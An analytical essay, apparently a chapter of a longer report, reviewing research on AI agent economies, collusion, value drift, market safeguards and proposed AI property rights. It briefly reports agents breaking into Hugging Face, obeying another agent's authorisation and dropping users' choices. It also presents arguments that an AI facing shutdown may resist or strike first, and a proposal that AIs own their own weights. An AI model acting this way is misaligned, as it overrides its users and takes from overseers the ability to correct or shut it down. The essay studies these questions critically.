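States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Citizens could still vote for laws to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from agents would have more money to oppose such laws and sway public opinion.

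None of this has to happen. Elections, courts and constitutions may keep working after a government comes to need its citizens less. Norway has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues, though it still needs its citizens' work, so it is only a partial test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The two may be hard to combine, because people who lost their incomes would stop paying for AI products, and that money helps fund further progress.

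#### How much legal control protects people

The law also favors owners. Andon Labs, not its agent Luna, holds the lease on Luna's shop. As long as this remains the rule, the profits from agents' work will belong to people or to companies that people own, and shareholders want homes and medical care as much as workers do. This is a strong argument against the idea that the economy might stop serving humans altogether, but it is less reassuring for people who own few shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but redistribution would require governments that still answer to their citizens.

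Legal control may also mean little in practice if agents make too many decisions too quickly for their owners to follow. In Anthropic's experiment with rival program rewrites, for example, some agents gave up their users' choice of language after losing a contest the agents had arranged among themselves.

### Populations that learn only from one another

Agents might drift away from human interests even without competition. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that no society of agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once.

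Their proof represents safety as an ideal distribution, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it would have if agents wrote as people wanted. The agents repeatedly generate text, select some of it by their own standards and train on the result. They are isolated if π* affects their next state only through their current state, Θ_t. A standard theorem of information theory then gives

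$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

where I is the amount of information that the agents' state contains about the ideal. Isolated agents therefore can't learn anything new about what people want. But they don't have to lose what they already know, because the two sides can be equal. A population that copied itself exactly would lose nothing.

To derive the loss, Wang and colleagues also assume that a behaviour becomes less likely on average when it and everything similar to it are absent from the text that agents train on. Rare behaviour may be absent because that text is a limited sample. If a safe response appears on average once in 10,000 outputs and the agents train on 10,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no example. The assumption is plausible, but it means that the decline is partly a premise of the proof.

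The proof therefore shows that isolated agents cannot recover guidance they have lost, and it describes one way they might lose it. It does not establish that safety is impossible. Isolated agents could store a copy of their original model and return to it if they drifted too far. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest this kind of rollback, which requires no new information from people.

They also tested two small systems over 20 rounds, both using the model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions for another to answer, and the software retrained both. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, they tried to break the agents' safety rules with 50 harmful requests and asked 817 questions to test truthfulness. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness declined.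 In the memory system, safety declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

These results fit the theory, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with agents that received human feedback over the same number of rounds. They cite earlier research showing that further training can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it to, so retraining might have had this effect even if the agents had not been isolated. The score of 3.6 also suggests that the attack already worked quite well at the start.

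Their examples from Moltbook are weaker evidence. They describe the site as a closed system without human intervention, but owners wrote the agents' instructions and often prompted them. They also count a thread in which agents joked about a leaked access key as collusion, although the same agents warned others not to use the key and recommended replacing it.

Complete isolation is unlikely in business, because customers complain and developers release new models. More often, agents may be able to consult people but take guidance from one another instead, like the agent on OpenAI's board that treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

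### When alignment holds people's values in place

Tying agents closely to what people want now could cause the opposite problem. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn of value lock-in, where assistants keep steering people back to their old values, which makes it harder for people to adapt when the world changes.

Everyone in their mathematical model has a personal assistant. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would suit current conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The person's values move a fraction α of the way towards M and a fraction w towards E. People also influence one another and change at random, but these effects can be left out of a simple case where everyone is alike. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the rules imply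 that people will eventually trail behind them by

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without any influence from the assistant, the gap would be v/w. If α is 0.2 and the assistant updates its picture at a rate of 0.2, the gap doubles to 2v/w. If the assistant updates at a rate of 0.02, the gap is 11v/w. If it never updated its picture, the person would fall further and further behind.

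People may not notice, because in the model they trust an assistant whose values match their own, even if those values fit the world poorly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and recommend alignment that adapts over time.

Part of this conclusion depends on how Tomašev and colleagues set up their model, which assumes that one set of values suits current conditions best and that people benefit from moving towards it. They acknowledge that people may be right to resist when society changes for the worse. The evidence that AI can influence beliefs is stronger. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the AI in that experiment changed people's minds, whereas lock-in would keep people from changing theirs.

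An assistant that adapts to its user's preferences would also adapt to changes in those preferences that it or other agents had caused. If agents gradually persuaded people to want whatever suited the agents' owners, a survey might show no divergence, because people would be getting what they said they wanted. To detect it, researchers would have to track how people's preferences had changed and compare them with those of similar people who rarely used an assistant.

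## Proposals for keeping agent economies tied to human interests

People can also try to prevent divergence by deciding where agents trade and under what rules, instead of relying on each agent's values. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want this done before large agent markets form by accident. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they arose unplanned as people adopted agents, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or open to it. If a sandbox economy is open, a crisis in either economy can spread to the other.

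Cases from earlier sections fit the four combinations roughly:

| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Magentic Marketplace, where simulated customers bought from simulated businesses | Project Deal, where Claude agents traded people's real belongings |
| Unplanned | Loans among Zhang and Shang's agents, in energy that had no value outside the experiment | Agents' payments for data and model responses through x402 |

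The unplanned cases are imperfect examples because people designed part of each. Zhang and Shang designed the currency but not the lending, and Coinbase designed x402 but not the market that uses it. Unplanned, sealed economies are hard to find because someone usually has to seal them off deliberately. OpenAI's message board was close to one at first, inside a test the company meant to keep closed, until the agents broke into Hugging Face.

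Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned, open economy unless people intervene. They compare the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden stock market collapse. No single company can prevent this by sealing off its own agents, and it might lose business if it tried. A completely sealed economy would also be useless, because nothing its agents produced could reach anyone. The researchers therefore favour controlled openings, such as a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. That could slow the spread of a financial crash, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which did their damage without spending anything.

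### Auctions with equal budgets

In Project Deal, people with a stronger agent got better prices. To reduce such advantages, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could spend on shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of goods passes his "envy test" for fairness if nobody would rather have another person's share, including any money that person has left.

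Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have 100 credits each, and the auction offers ten hours of computing tonight and ten tomorrow. Ana and Ben have deadlines, so they value an hour tonight at 3 points and an hour tomorrow at 1. Chen values an hour on either day at 1 point. The bidding settles at 20 credits an hour for tonight and 10 for tomorrow. Ana and Ben get five hours each tonight, worth 15 points to each, and Chen gets ten hours tomorrow, worth 10 points.

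Nobody wants to swap, because Chen's hours would be worth only 10 points to Ana or Ben, and their hours would be worth only 5 to Chen. All three also do better than they would with an equal split of both nights, which would give Ana and Ben about 13.3 points each and Chen 6.7. If Ana had started with 150 credits, tonight's price would have risen to 25. Ana would have bought six hours and Ben four, and Ben would have envied Ana.

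But equal budgets do not make up for an agent that bids badly. If Chen's agent misread its instructions and spent everything on tonight's hours, the price would reach 30 and each person would get three hours and 20 minutes. This division would pass the envy test because all three shares would be the same. But if the auction ended there, tomorrow's hours would go to waste and everyone would be worse off. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents may bid better, and that the auction would need some other way to include people who have no agent.

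People could also cheat by posing as several users. If every agent on Moltbook had been given an equal budget, for example, the average owner would have had 88 budgets. The proposed remedy is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a unique human. Some systems rely on verified people to vouch for others, while Worldcoin scans people's irises.

### Mission economies

Agents in an ordinary market work on whatever pays, so one proposal is a "mission economy", a concept associated with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, in which people agree on a public goal and arrange the market so that contributing to it pays. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small trials, such as managing a university's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district.

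On the university's grid, an agent might earn credits for reducing electricity use at peak times. If it relied on another agent's weather forecast, it would give the forecaster part of those credits, and the forecaster would pass a share to whoever supplied its data. Agents would then have a reason to specialise in work useful to others, even if no person sees it.

The contribution is hard to measure. An agent that earns credits for lower electricity use might switch off the ventilation in a laboratory. A group can make this problem worse because agents copy each other's successful tricks, as some of DeepMind's mathematics agents did.

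Critics also object to mission economies for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper cites objections that such programmes oversimplify problems, rely too much on governments and favour chosen industries. Progress towards one goal can harm another, as when an environmental policy holds back growth in poorer countries. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complex. But better coordination would not help people agree on the mission, and it could make a badly chosen one more harmful.

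### Institutions for groups of agents

A group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes the report. If such groups could eventually do every task that people routinely do, the network would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though no developer had built or tested it as a whole. The paper calls this patchwork AGI and presents it as a hypothesis about future networks.

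*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between checking that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe. To close it, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for individual agents, oversight of the whole market, and outside regulation. They expect every layer to fail sometimes, so the layers need to fail in different ways. That could be hard to arrange if AI systems do much of the oversight, because an overseer may run on the same model as some of the agents it watches, as in METR's investigation.

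#### Identity and reputation

Under the proposal, every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Moltbook, by contrast, has linked few of its registered agents to a verified person.

A reliable identity lets an agent build a reputation. A marketplace could sign a certificate stating that a seller had completed its past deals, and a new buyer could check the signature. The certificate would be only as trustworthy as the marketplace, and buyers would have to check it. At least one agent on OpenAI's board failed to check a signed order.

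#### Deposits, fees and pauses

Agents might also have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work. If an independent overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Deposits work only if someone minds losing them. Many of the agents that volunteered for dangerous experiments on OpenAI's board believed they had already failed, so a deposit might not have deterred them. It could still have given their owner a reason to supervise them more closely.

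Small fees on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding a system. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have paid $2,400 for the 2.4 million requests they sent in one run. The fee would also apply to useful requests, so it would have to be low enough not to discourage them.

A circuit breaker would slow or stop trading when activity became unstable, and the market would reopen after a review. Because the pause would be automatic, it wouldn't depend on someone recognising the danger in time. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew of an improvised message board but let the test continue.

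#### Oversight and the concentration of power

Monitoring would cover groups of agents as well as individuals, to detect when agents were fixing prices, accumulating resources or gaining collective abilities that no member had alone. Independent human overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene, and no single group or owner could control more than a set amount of computing power.

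These protections could put careful businesses at a disadvantage, because safety checks make agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate, though customers have little reason to do so when an unsafe agent would harm someone else.

The institutions could also become dangerous, because whoever can freeze an agent's money or revoke its identity has power over everyone who relies on that agent. A company, a government or a group of agents might take control of the institutions and use them for its own ends. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger but leave open how to keep the overseers accountable.

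### When enforced rules changed a group's behaviour

Most of these ideas are untested, but *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of warnings and fines in a simulated market. Two firms run by language models chose how much of two goods to produce. They could increase their profits by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one good mostly to its rival.

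The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion written into the firms' prompts, and enforcement. In the enforced version, a program examined only public information, such as how much each firm produced. A firm that appeared to be dividing the market received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and in some cases a temporary suspension. It could regain good standing by competing again. The program never changed a firm's decisions directly.

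| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The reasoning behind the fines is that a firm interested only in profit should stop colluding if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in a round, p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of that penalty. If collusion adds $300 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty needs to be at least $1,200. With a written ban and no enforcement, S is zero, so the ban works only if the firm cares about obeying it. For GPT-5 mini, the average collusion score was even higher with the ban (3.6) than without any rules (2.9).

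Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, including those that paired models from different companies. The rules seem to have worked partly by correcting firms that had already begun to collude, not only by deterring them in advance. At least one firm received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the program issued 427 fines.

The result may also overstate the benefit to buyers. The program penalised firms for specialising in one good and for dominating its market, and the collusion score is based on the same two features. Firms could have learned to avoid both while still restricting output in some other way. Lower profits suggest that competition increased, but the fines also reduced profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to get around fixed thresholds and that a market with two sellers is very simple. Still, the experiment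 is good evidence that enforcement can change a group's behaviour when a written instruction does not.

### Laws for companies, not for groups of agents

Current AI laws mainly regulate companies and their products. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies and others that provide or deploy AI systems, and on providers of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of the most advanced models. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites that act's provisions on whether a model could give expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither law makes a group of agents with different owners legally responsible for what the group does.

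This matters more when agents from many owners together cause harm that no single owner's agent would have caused alone, and less when one company runs the whole group, as OpenAI did with the agents on its message board. Competition law can apply to several firms at once, but US law on price-fixing requires an agreement among them.

Both DeepMind papers recommend new liability rules modelled on company law, which can hold a firm responsible without identifying the employee at fault. A group of agents could be held liable in a similar way. Unlike a company, though, a temporary group of agents may have no assets for a court to seize, so the rules would have to specify which owners pay and how they share the cost. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge more for riskier agents and might refuse to cover the riskiest.

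The best-known technical standards for agents are Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers communicate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. These standards make it easier for agents to form groups, but they do not specify what a group may do or who is responsible for its actions.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

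All these measures assume that people own the agents and can switch them off. The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that this arrangement could lead to conflict once AI systems match human abilities and pursue long-term goals of their own. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

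Suppose a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, and a replacement would share 80%. The company has good reason to shut down or reprogram the first AI. If the AI expects this, it has reason to resist or attack first, which gives the company reason to act even sooner. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI would achieve little because it already expects to lose everything. A promise never to shut it down would not be credible, because people would find the promise burdensome to keep and could change the law later.

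#### How contracts change the incentives

Trade, unlike such a promise, benefits both sides. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a buyer and a seller who cannot rely on a court. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff, then the seller's.

| | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Buyer pays | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

The buyer does better by not paying, whatever the seller does, and the seller does better by keeping the goods. They therefore end up with 1 each, although an honest trade would give them 3 each. If a court can enforce the contract, both get 2 when only one side keeps the bargain. The buyer then gets 3 instead of 2 by paying if the seller delivers, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. The seller's incentives change in the same way, so both keep the bargain.

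Salib and Goldstein expect peace between people and AI systems to come from many small trades. People might offer computing power, for example, in return for a new medicine. An attack would end this trade and its future benefits. One large contract could not rule out war, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue.

The argument depends on how likely the AI thinks trade is to continue. For example, if trade is worth 3 units a year to an AI and the AI thinks it has a 95% chance of continuing each year, its expected total value is 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60 units. An attack would have to be worth more than that. If the AI thinks the chance is only 50%, the total falls to 6 units, and an attack becomes much more tempting.

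People would therefore need to keep having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI systems became better at every task. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines would do better to pay a person $200 for stocktaking than to spend an hour doing it itself. But this works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it could run a copy of itself to do the stocktaking for $5 an hour, it would have no reason to hire the person.

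Salib and Goldstein add that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter them with fines. An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggests that today's agents don't need to own property for fines to affect them. The simulated firms in the experiment owned nothing, but they responded to fines because their goal was to make a profit. Property may matter more for a system with goals that nobody assigned to it.

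#### Would rights speed up the loss of control?

The same rights could help AI systems build an economy that people do not control. A system with its own money could buy computing power, run more copies of itself and earn more. People could lose influence over the economy as a whole, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, even if no system attacked or defrauded anyone and each trade benefited the person who agreed to it.

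Salib and Goldstein consider whether AI systems might use contracts to gain power and become more dangerous. They reply that where the rights made any difference, they would on balance make conflict less likely. This reasonably answers the fear of violence, but it does not fully address the loss of control, because a peaceful AI could still outbid people for land and energy. They also suggest that the law could punish AI systems for seeking too much power. Governments would have to remain strong enough, and willing, to enforce such a law against very wealthy systems.

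Another concern is that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a fair procedure could balance an AI's rights against human safety, and that an off-switch would be at least as safe and practical with such a procedure as without AI rights. Agents can organise themselves within hours, as OpenAI's did, so the procedure would probably need to allow an immediate shutdown, with a hearing afterwards.

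*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. This right would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that AI systems would have reason to stay loyal to such an arrangement because it would also protect them from one another. But it would stop developers from withdrawing a model that behaves badly, which has been one of their most effective safeguards so far.

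Today's agents would gain little from the bargain that Salib and Goldstein describe. Many run for only hours, so the promise of future trade gives them little reason to behave well, and their owners can be made to pay for the harm they cause. The bargain makes more sense for systems that last for years and that people cannot reliably switch off. Deciding when to offer it would be hard. Granting rights early could speed up the growth of an economy outside human control, but if people wait, they might have too little left to trade.
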